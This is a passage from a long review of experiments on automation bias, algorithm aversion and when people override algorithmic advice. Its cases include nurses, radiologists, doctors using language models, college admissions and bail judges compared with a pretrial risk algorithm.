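| Task | Missed without the aid | Missed when the aid gave no prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight (Skitka) | 3% | 41% | 38 points |
| Simulated prescribing (Lyell and colleagues) | 49% | 78% | 29 points |
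| Breast screening (Sánchez) | 29% | 61% | 32 points |

The tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the similar differences may be a coincidence. But all three groups were much more likely to miss something when their aid did not flag it than when they had no aid.

The researchers also tracked the screening readers' eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers fixed their gaze on the cancers less often, and for less time, when the software had failed to mark them. This suggests that part of the problem is where readers look, since a radiologist who never examines a patch of tissue cannot weigh what it shows against the absence of a mark. The study was small, though, and the researchers had deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors.

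### Misleading advice with the evidence in view

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, tested AI support for nurses in an experiment where participants could see the evidence against wrong advice. The sample was 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Each participant assessed ten patients they were supposedly monitoring remotely and rated their concern for each from 0 to 10. Performing well meant giving high ratings to patients heading towards an emergency and low ratings to the others.

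All participants could see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction of the chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, annotations pointing out relevant data, both, or neither. Some of the predictions were accurate, some mediocre and some badly wrong.

Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones made it more than 100% worse. The university does not explain how the researchers calculated these percentages. The loss could describe an increase in the distance between the ratings given and the ideal ratings on the concern scale, since a share of correct answers cannot fall by more than 100%. For example, suppose the ideal rating for a stable patient is 0. If a nurse working alone gives him a 3, and a false prediction leads her to give him a 7, her error more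 than doubles.

The annotations had very little influence, even when they pointed to data that contradicted the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Unlike the unmarked cancers, this evidence was highlighted. So directing people to the right data is not always enough to make them reject bad advice.

The nurses did worst when the algorithm was furthest from the truth, although large errors might seem easier to catch than subtle ones. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, cite a similar result by Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. If this holds generally, human operators provide the least protection against an algorithm's largest errors.

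Morey and colleagues tested many more people than most experiments of this kind, but only 12 were qualified nurses, too few to show much about the effect of experience. They argue more broadly that developers should test people and the algorithm together, on cases where the algorithm performs well, moderately and badly. An average over ordinary cases would mostly measure how people behave when the advice is good.

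### Doctors and faulty language-model advice

Most of the older experiments used alarms, gauges or simple suggestions. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) write that research on automation bias in modern AI-driven workplaces is still limited. Language models may present a different problem because they give advice in fluent prose, which Sánchez suggests could convey more confidence than the advice deserves. Sánchez found no study that tested this directly.

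A randomised trial tested the effect of faulty language-model advice on 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions whenever they wanted. One group had the model's unaltered suggestions. For the other group, the researchers deliberately put clinically significant errors into the suggestions on three of the six cases, and those physicians' diagnostic reasoning was less accurate.

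The course therefore did not fully protect the physicians from bad suggestions. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. It also had no group that worked without advice, so the difference between the two groups combines the harm from bad suggestions with the loss of good ones, as in the mammography experiment.

Another experiment that Sánchez cites suggests that the term "automation bias" may be too narrow. Researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributing it to an AI system for some and to a human expert for others. The advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. Skitka had concluded from the flight experiment that automation bias is unique to automated settings, but she compared students who had a monitor with students who had no help. A human assistant who read out the gauges, sometimes incorrectly,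 might have misled the students just as often.

Much of what researchers call automation bias may be a general difficulty in judging advice that is usually good. The errors do the same harm whatever their source, but if a hospital tried to prevent them by replacing its software with a second doctor's opinion, staff might follow that doctor's mistakes too.

### Two scores for the same college applicant

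Experimenters cannot ethically plant errors in real decisions about people's lives, because some would be worse off. Lee and colleagues varied an algorithm's output in real admissions at a selective US university without giving anyone a score from a model they knew to be inferior.

The researchers built two models that estimated an applicant's chance of admission, one from the previous year's admissions data and the other from the previous two years'. Each model converted its estimate into a score from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which score to show the admissions officers, who did not know which model had produced it. If the officers relied heavily on the score, applicants with two different scores would do better when the officers saw the higher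 one.

Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, the higher score raised the chance of admission by an average of 0.42 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that arbitrary differences between the models had little effect on the officers' decisions, and that the officers treated the score as one consideration among many.

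The result rules out a large average effect but not a modest one. With a standard error of 0.33 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when the officers saw the lower score, so an increase of 1.1 points would improve an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. The pattern was no clearer when the gap between the scores was larger. Among applicants whom the two-year model scored higher, seeing the higher score raised admissions by 3.7 points when the gap was four and lowered them by 4.7 points when it was five.

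It is also unclear whether the officers were using the score wisely or ignoring it. Ignoring every score would protect them from a bad model but also keep them from benefiting from a good one. Lee and colleagues infer that the scores influenced decisions because applicants with higher displayed scores were more likely to be admitted. But the models had learned to predict admission from the same kind of information that officers use, so higher-scoring applicants would have been admitted more often even if no officer had looked at a score.

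This experiment does not measure h, because neither score was wrong and no admissions decision is objectively correct. The score was also less forceful than the advice in the other experiments. The flight students saw a direct instruction and the nurses saw a prominent red bar, while the officers' score had no cut-off and came with no recommended decision. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to consider. Their expertise, the real consequences and the weaker form of the advice could each explain their smaller response.

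### What planted errors can measure

Researchers plant many errors so that they have enough to analyse. If an AI system's suggestions were wrong 1% of the time, a radiologist would have to read about 1,200 mammograms to see 12 wrong ones. Dratsch and colleagues instead made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong. In the trial with language-model advice, half the cases contained errors, and in the flight experiment the monitor failed on 12 of 100 events.

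The failure rate chosen for an experiment largely determines whether an aid appears to help overall. In the flight experiment, students with the monitor got 94% of events right when it worked, compared with 82% for students without it. When it failed, they got 47% right, compared with 99%. The monitor therefore raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on events where it worked and lowered it by about 52 where it failed. If the students had behaved the same way at any failure rate, these effects would have cancelled out at a rate of about 20%. At 2%, the monitor would have raised overall accuracy by about 11 points, more than double the actual gain.

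People probably check an algorithm's advice less when its errors are rare. Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical of its later advice. An operator who sees an error every few minutes has more reason to check than one who sees an error once a year. Because errors are more frequent in laboratory experiments than at work, the experiments may underestimate how often people follow wrong advice at work. Their low stakes could instead lead to overestimates, since a doctor may check more carefully when a real patient could die. Researchers cannot correct laboratory figures for both effects without evidence of how large they are.

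*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of automated readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Nobody planted the errors in these readings, so they offer a partial check on the experiments. Clinicians accepted incorrect diagnoses of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm and blood-thinning drugs. A quarter is much lower than the 65% in the flight experiment, but the tasks are too different for the comparison to isolate the effect of the stakes. The study does show that commission errors also happen outside the laboratory and affect patients.

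Most of these experiments are also short. The flights in Skitka's experiment lasted about 67 minutes in total. Wang and Baiocchi distinguish the immediate effect of an algorithm, when someone first uses it, from the habituation effect, the further change in results as the person gets used to it. A single session mostly measures the immediate effect. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, the difference between how a person performs after an algorithm is taken away and how she would have performed if she had never used it.

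Researchers have to follow people for much longer to measure an effect on their skill. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland, who began using AI to help them find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In the three months before they started using AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the colonoscopies in the study. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of those done without AI. The study was not randomised, and a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the decline. If the endoscopists did become less skilled, they may also have become less able to notice adenomas that the software missed.

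## Experiments in which people rejected advice that was right

Whether overrides help also depends on f, the probability that an operator rejects a correct recommendation. Some experimenters have studied such rejections by offering people predictions from an algorithm that was more accurate than most of them.

### Betting against a better forecaster

The 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues reports five experiments on algorithm aversion. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They saw eight facts, such as test scores and essay quality, about each of a series of real former students, and predicted the student's performance as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made its own predictions from the same facts.

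Each participant then had to choose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile. The choice applied to all ten students, so participants could not use the model's predictions for some and their own for others.

Before the bet, the researchers randomly varied what people knew. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned how far off they had been. Another saw the model's results for 15 students, a third saw both sets of results, and a fourth saw none.

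People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform their own forecasts. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the human forecaster's errors, which were usually larger than the model's, did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human.

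In the first experiment, the model's predictions would have earned an average of $1.78 and the participants' own $1.38, so people who bet on themselves could expect to earn about 22% less than if they had bet on the model. In two other experiments, participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers. The model's errors were about half the size of theirs, and betting on themselves cost them 35% to 40% of the bonus.

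The admissions model must also have looked unimpressive. Its average bonus of $1.78 means that it came within five percentiles fewer than two times in ten. Someone who watched 15 of its predictions would have seen about twelve misses, and to see that the model was better, she would have had to notice that its misses were smaller than her own. Many people had expected far more accuracy. In one of the airline experiments, participants who had seen no results guessed that the model would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. They were just as unrealistic about themselves, expecting about 17 and getting two, but disappointment with their own forecasts changed their behaviour much less.

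Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the pattern to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing each make mistakes. Confidence in the model fell in all four experiments that tested this, while confidence in the human forecaster fell significantly in only one. Lost confidence doesn't fully explain the pattern, though, because most people who were equally confident in both still bet on the human. Participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. Even if that is true in general, it could not help them win this bet, because they got no feedback during the last ten predictions.

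These experiments are an imperfect guide to overrides because participants had to accept or reject the model entirely, whereas a doctor who distrusts a ranking can follow it for most patients and reject it for a few. This difference seems to matter. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. The power to override may therefore make people more willing to use an algorithm. If so, a fair assessment of overrides would also count the good advice that people follow only because they are free to reject it.

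### Lay people who preferred the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem at first to contradict all this. They asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise. The measure was weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If someone guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, receives advice that he weighs 163, and changes her guess to 153, she has moved halfway toward the advice and so given it a weight of 50%.

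In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their estimates an average of 45% of the way toward it, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. The researchers found the same preference when people predicted the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and how attractive one stranger would find another (38% against 26%). When they asked 119 other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the average prediction was that people would give the algorithm's advice less weight than other people's.

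The two sets of results are consistent once we account for what people knew and what the alternative to the algorithm was. Logg and colleagues showed people no record of the algorithm's errors, and participants in the 2015 experiments who had seen no errors also tended to choose the model or were about evenly split. Logg and colleagues then reused the airline task, again without showing any past results. They found that 88% of people chose the model over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Much of the apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be excessive trust in oneself. That is the more relevant problem for overrides, because an operator who rejects a recommendation usually replaces it with her own judgement.

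People can prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still show algorithm aversion as defined earlier, by giving the algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates, and others that it came from one randomly chosen person. A participant's own guess adds almost nothing to an average of 314 estimates, so the algorithm's advice warranted a weight of nearly 100%, while the single person's advice warranted about 50%. Participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the person's (34% versus 24%), but fell further short of the weight it warranted.

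Expertise made people less open to advice. Logg and colleagues compared 301 lay people with 70 professionals who worked on national security, mostly for the US government. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm, and when it came from an algorithm their forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's. The evidence on accuracy is thin, though, because it rests on three events. One was a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016. The advice put the probability at 12%, but the event happened, so an expert who ignored that advice was right to do so.

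Other work suggests that people respond to an algorithm's performance, at least when they are told about it. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed a study that had reported a general preference for human medical care. They found this preference only when the human and the AI had equally good records. When people knew that the AI had done better, they preferred it. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* similarly reports that the aversion disappears as the AI's reported past error gets smaller. *In Praise of Computation*, however, reports a mixed response to information. People split about equally between a human and an algorithm in a simple choice, and after learning something about the algorithm, many moved towards it while many others did not move at all.

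The way participants are paid is another reason for caution about laboratory results. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI. Of the 88 papers that described the components of their payment scheme, 41 mentioned only a base payment. Participants on a flat fee lose no money by rejecting good advice, so some of their overrides may reflect indifference. Indifference cannot explain the results of Dietvorst and colleagues, who paid for accuracy, but it could explain part of the used-car result.

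### Radiologists who moved towards the AI and did no better

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients, a task close to their normal work. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

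The researchers varied whether radiologists saw an AI system's probabilities with each X-ray, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI system used only the X-ray, so the history was private information for the radiologists. Some radiologists read the same patient's X-ray under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings to make them less likely to remember their earlier answers.

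Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every patient. They counted an abnormality as present if the specialists' average estimate of its probability was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel. The main results cover two broad categories, abnormal patches in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

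By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. Their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, so they had not simply ignored it, and only 16% said in a survey afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate. The clinical history did help, reducing their average distance from the panel's verdict by 4%.

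Gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the average. The AI's predictions improved the radiologists' answers when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worsened them when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but worsened the answers of those who would otherwise have been confident that the abnormality was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues trace these losses to two mistakes in combining evidence, which they describe with a formula based on odds. (A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.) In simplified form,

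log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading).

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. An ideal reader would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and her own reading (d), after allowing for anything the two have in common. In the version of the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists gave their own readings nearly full weight (d = 0.88) and the AI's evidence about a quarter of full weight (b = 0.26).

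Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, and the AI has independent evidence that is four times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. Her odds should rise from 0.25 to 1, a probability of 50%. With the estimated weights, she ends up at only about 30%. If she recommends follow-up only when the probability is at least 40%, she has rejected advice that should have changed her decision.

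Underweighting the AI's prediction cannot by itself explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists perform worse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a reader who gives her own reading full weight and makes only this mistake never does worse for seeing the prediction, because she adjusts her assessment in the right direction, but too little. The other mistake is treating the AI's prediction as independent of her own reading when both come from the same X-ray.

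Suppose that 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on one patient's scan and puts the chance of an abnormality at 30%. The AI's prediction is also 30%, entirely because of the same shadow. She has learned nothing new and should stay at 30%. If she counts the AI's prediction as separate evidence and gives it full weight, she will raise her estimate to 62%. Even with the low weight that the researchers estimated, she would reach about 40%. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

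A radiologist can therefore rely too little on the AI's new information and too much on information she already has. This also resolves the apparent conflict with the mammography experiment, in which radiologists followed many wrong suggestions. Telling radiologists to trust the software more would correct the underweighting of new information but make them double count what they already know even more.

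The evidence for underweighting is stronger than the evidence for double counting. In all three versions of the model the researchers estimated, b was well below d. The case for double counting depends more on which version fits best, and the researchers had not registered that analysis in advance. However, the model explains the harm from uncertain predictions only when it includes double counting. Radiologists also varied a lot, and 48% did better on average with the AI.

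These radiologists could have added fairly little to the AI's accuracy at most. A common measure of diagnostic accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the abnormality gets a higher score than one without it. This was 85% for the AI alone and 88% for the best combination of the AI with a radiologist's reading. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, made a similar proposal with the cardiologist Eric Topol in an editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). But the study's conclusion depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes. If they learned to combine the evidence correctly, many more cases would be best left to a radiologist with the AI's help.

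Clinicians in other specialties also stick to their first judgements. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied greatly. In the study of MRI scans, the researchers found a strong "self-anchoring" bias that reduced the AI's potential benefit.

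### Doctors who had to ask for the answer

The radiologists saw the AI's prediction whether they wanted it or not, but a doctor using a chatbot has to ask for advice, so she can miss a right answer without rejecting it.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which fifty doctors worked through written cases, some with their usual reference sources and others with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers themselves gave GPT-4 the cases, it scored 16 points higher than the doctors who did not have it.

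Rejecting right answers is only one possible reason the doctors scored lower than the model. The doctors wrote their own questions, whereas the researchers gave the model the full case with a carefully written prompt. A doctor who asked only about one symptom might never have seen the diagnosis that the researchers obtained. The scoring also gave credit for listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis, so a doctor could reach the right diagnosis and still lose points for a brief answer. The trial did not measure how much rejected answers, poor questions and the scoring each contributed to the gap.

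*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 70 clinicians in which the AI assessed each case itself, then produced a synthesis comparing its assessment with the clinician's. Clinicians with conventional resources scored 75% on average. Those who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own scored 85%, those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, and the AI alone scored 90%. Ensuring that clinicians saw the AI's opinion closed between about half and two-thirds of the 15-point gap between conventional resources and the AI alone. Rejecting its advice could plausibly explain a net loss of at most the remaining five to eight points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The cases and the software differed from those in the 2024 trial, so these proportions are only a rough guide to it, but they suggest that how doctors used GPT-4 mattered at least as much as their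 willingness to accept its answers.

In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients, for example which treatment or test to choose next. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Doctors can therefore benefit from working with a language model, although those in the group's 2024 trial did not. All these trials used written cases, however, and a real patient may tell the doctor things that nobody has typed into the model.

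### The average across 106 experiments

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) is the largest synthesis of such experiments. They collected 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the 370 resulting comparisons in standard deviations so that they could average results from different tasks.

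On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The first comparison is relevant to a hospital that will keep its doctors in any case, because it shows whether the software improves their decisions, which it usually does. The second is relevant if the hospital could let the software decide alone.

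When people alone outperformed the AI, combining the two beat both, and improved on the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations. The break-even formula gives one reason to expect this pattern. The more accurate the algorithm is, the better an operator must be at telling its right advice from its wrong advice to improve on it. People who are better at the task than the algorithm are also more likely to be able to tell the two apart.

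The averages combine very different tasks, and a pair can do worse than a strong AI alone either by rejecting its good advice or by failing to seek it. The comparison with "the better of the two" is also slightly unfair to the pair. If a person and an AI are equally good, one of them will usually score higher in a given experiment by luck, and the pair has to match that higher score. This could account for part of the average loss of 0.23, but it does not easily explain why a clear gain becomes a clear loss when the AI is the stronger of the two.

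## Bail judges compared with the algorithm they overrode

In most laboratory experiments on algorithmic advice, the researchers know the right answer, but in a bail court nobody does. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. She may release him on his promise to return, add conditions such as drug treatment, or demand money that he forfeits if he misses court. If he can't pay, he stays in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Keith White, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. White could not pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

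No court record can show whether White would have come to court and stayed out of trouble if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced the same problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which compares bail judges with a machine-learning algorithm, because their data contained crimes only by defendants whom judges had released. The problem is called "selective labels" because a case's recorded outcome is its label, and the judge's decision determines which cases have one.

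Suppose an algorithm would release 100 people. A judge released 80 of them, eight of whom offended, and jailed the other 20. The algorithm's misconduct rate is between 8%, if none of the 20 would have offended, and 28%, if all of them would have. It is 10% if the 20 would have offended at the same rate as the 80. But the judge may have jailed them because of something alarming that the algorithm did not take into account, in which case 10% is too low and the comparison is unfair to the judge.

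### Overrides in one large city

Angelova and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg's group as evidence that an algorithm can do much better than a judge working alone. Their own study examined judges who see an algorithm's advice and may reject it. The data cover 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm gave points for facts such as prior arrests and age at first arrest, then converted the totals into two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. A new-arrest score of 6 produced the recommendation "detain". All other defendants got some form of "release", often with regular check-ins.

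| Recommendation | Cases | Judge followed it | Judge overrode it | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 31,992 | 28,208 | 3,784 | 12% |
| Detain | 5,863 | 2,721 | 3,142 | 54% |
| All | 37,855 | 30,929 | 6,926 | 18% |

Judges overrode recommendations to detain at a far higher rate than recommendations to release. But because the algorithm recommended release much more often, they jailed more people against its advice than they released against it. Judges took some account of the advice, since the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from "release" to "detain".

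Some of these overrides depended on whether the defendant could pay bail as well as on the judge's opinion. Angelova and colleagues counted anyone who paid bail as released and anyone who could not pay as detained. In 82% of the cases where a defendant was released despite a "detain" recommendation, the defendant had paid bail. If a judge set the same bail for two defendants with "detain" recommendations and only one could afford it, the data would show one override and one case of agreement.

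### Separating skill from leniency

Among people whom judges released against a "detain" recommendation, 29% missed court or were arrested again, compared with 14% of those released on the algorithm's advice. This difference does not show that the overrides were mistaken, since the first group had the highest risk scores and more misconduct was likely. A judge might also think a 29% risk too low to justify jail.

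A judge's overall misconduct rate depends on how many people she releases as well as how well she chooses them, so it is no better as a measure. In a hypothetical example, two judges each see 1,000 defendants. If an algorithm released the 700 in each group with the lowest risk scores, their misconduct rate would be 10%. The rate would be 12% if it released 800 and 14% if it released 900. The algorithm's designers set the cut-off at 800.

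| | Share released | Misconduct among those released | Algorithm's misconduct at the same release rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm as designed | 80% | 12% | 12% |
| Strict judge | 70% | 11% | 10% |
| Lenient judge | 90% | 13% | 14% |

When the algorithm is set to release as many people as each judge did, the strict judge does worse than the algorithm and the lenient judge does better, the reverse of how they seem to compare with the algorithm as designed. Of the 700 people the strict judge released, 77 misbehaved, compared with 70 among the 700 with the lowest scores. Of the 900 the lenient judge released, 117 misbehaved, compared with 126 among the 900 with the lowest scores. A third judge who released exactly those 900 would override 100 "detain" recommendations and have a misconduct rate of 14%, two points above the algorithm as designed, entirely because she was more lenient.

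### Estimating what jailed defendants would have done

The third column of that table comes directly from court records. The algorithm would release some people whom the judge jailed, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate the fourth column, which they did in three steps.

The court ran day and night, with judges on a rota, so which judge a defendant faced depended largely on when police arrested him. Among defendants who came in at the same time and on the same kind of shift, the assignment was close to random. Each judge therefore saw people with about the same average risk, and the researchers could use one judge's results to help fill the gaps in another's.

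If one judge released everyone below a certain risk score, the misconduct rate among her defendants in that group would estimate the rate for the whole group, including people whom stricter judges jailed. Where no judge released the whole group, the researchers drew a line through the judges' results and extended it to full release. For example, if judges who released 80% of the group had a misconduct rate of 12%, and those who released 90% had a rate of 13%, the line would reach 14% at full release. In the actual data, the estimated misconduct rate was 13.8% if judges had released everyone whom the algorithm recommended for release, and 14.7% if they had released every defendant.

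In the second step, they repeated this for a series of risk cut-offs to estimate the misconduct rate under the algorithm at any release rate from just under 70% to 100%. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Because a judge with few cases can look good or bad by luck, they corrected for chance and reported the share of judges who did better or worse than the algorithm rather than rating individual judges.

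On average, misconduct among the people judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people, an increase of about 15% relative to the average rate. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants.

The algorithm was only moderately accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a systematic review of six pretrial risk instruments, which gave a defendant who misbehaved a higher score than one who did not 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge with good private information ought to have plenty of room to improve on such a score, but she also has to recognise which of her information matters.

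The nine-tenths of judges who did worse than the algorithm on average may still have made some good overrides. A judge who made 60 good overrides and 80 bad ones would count as worse than the algorithm, although many defendants would have been right to prefer her decision. The method measures the combined effect of all a judge's disagreements with the algorithm's ranking, so it cannot identify which individual overrides were good.

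### What the better judges did differently

Judges' skill appears to be fairly stable. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the first half predicted performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. To find out what distinguished the better judges, the researchers put those with a less than 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm in a high-skill group and the rest in a low-skill group. Although this standard was generous, the high-skill group's overall misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

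The high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores. They also responded similarly to the facts it used, such as prior arrests. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from those facts alone. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than their model, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. So whatever else influenced their decisions seems to have helped the high-skill judges and hurt the low-skill ones.

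The judges usually made up their minds before the hearing, from a short written report, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. Most of their private information came from parts of the report that the algorithm did not use, including the defendant's address, a description of the charge and any warnings from a pretrial officer. Low-skill judges were 9 points less likely to release people with an out-of-state address than similar people without one; for high-skill judges the gap was 3 points. According to the researchers, an out-of-state address was a weak predictor of risk. A charge of violence against an adult was a stronger one, yet low-skill judges gave it less weight than high-skill judges did.

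Low-skill judges also reacted more to shocking cases. Judges occasionally heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony, such as homicide or rape, while free before trial. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case had no bearing on the next defendant. Over the next four shifts, high-skill judges' release rate hardly changed, but low-skill judges' rate fell by 5.6 percentage points. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that the drop was largest in the second shift, at about 12 points. Across all judges, release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. The additional people detained were mainly those the algorithm rated as low risk, and detaining them brought no detectable drop in misconduct.

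The groups also set different conditions of release. Low-skill judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to demand money, which required guessing what the defendant could afford because the report contained nothing on his finances. High-skill judges were 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill group put more weight on mental health, addiction and finances when setting bail, and less on race and gender.

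This finding about conditions makes "skill" harder to interpret. If treatment and supervision prevented some misconduct, part of the better judges' advantage may come from helping the people they released rather than from predicting who would offend. That would still be a good reason to let them override the algorithm, but a hospital or court could not reproduce that part of the advantage by selecting people who are good at prediction.

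Experience, gender, race, political party and a law degree did not clearly predict which group a judge belonged to. Of the seven background characteristics the researchers tested, only having been a police officer was clearly related to skill. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this result became statistically uncertain once the researchers considered all the characteristics together, so it is weak grounds for choosing bail judges. The difference in reactions to shocking cases also narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.064).

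### Testing the result

A judge might look unskilled because she has goals other than keeping misconduct as low as possible. Bail law leaves little room for other goals, but she could reasonably worry more about violence than about missed hearings. She could also depart from the law, for instance by being more lenient with young defendants. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants. They also varied how they estimated the missing outcomes.

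| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 90% | 69% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |
| White defendants only | 92% | 86% |
| Non-white defendants only | 80% | 44% |
| Curved line in place of a straight one | 98% | 92% |
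| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |

In every row, more than 75% of judges did worse than the algorithm. A preference for preventing violence cannot explain this, because judges did even worse on violent arrests than on misconduct in general. A concern for racial equality doesn't explain it well either, because the judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to have smaller gaps in release rates between white and non-white defendants of equal risk.

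The comparison with a lottery is much less certain. Estimates of the share of judges who did worse than chance range from 20% to 92%, and the main estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 97%. The comparison depends heavily on the estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would misbehave if all were released. Among those whom judges did release, 15.9% misbehaved. Together, these figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved, so the judges were jailing people who were safer on average than those they released. If the true overall figure were 16.7%, two standard errors higher, the jailed group's rate would be about 21% and the judges would have been doing better than chance.

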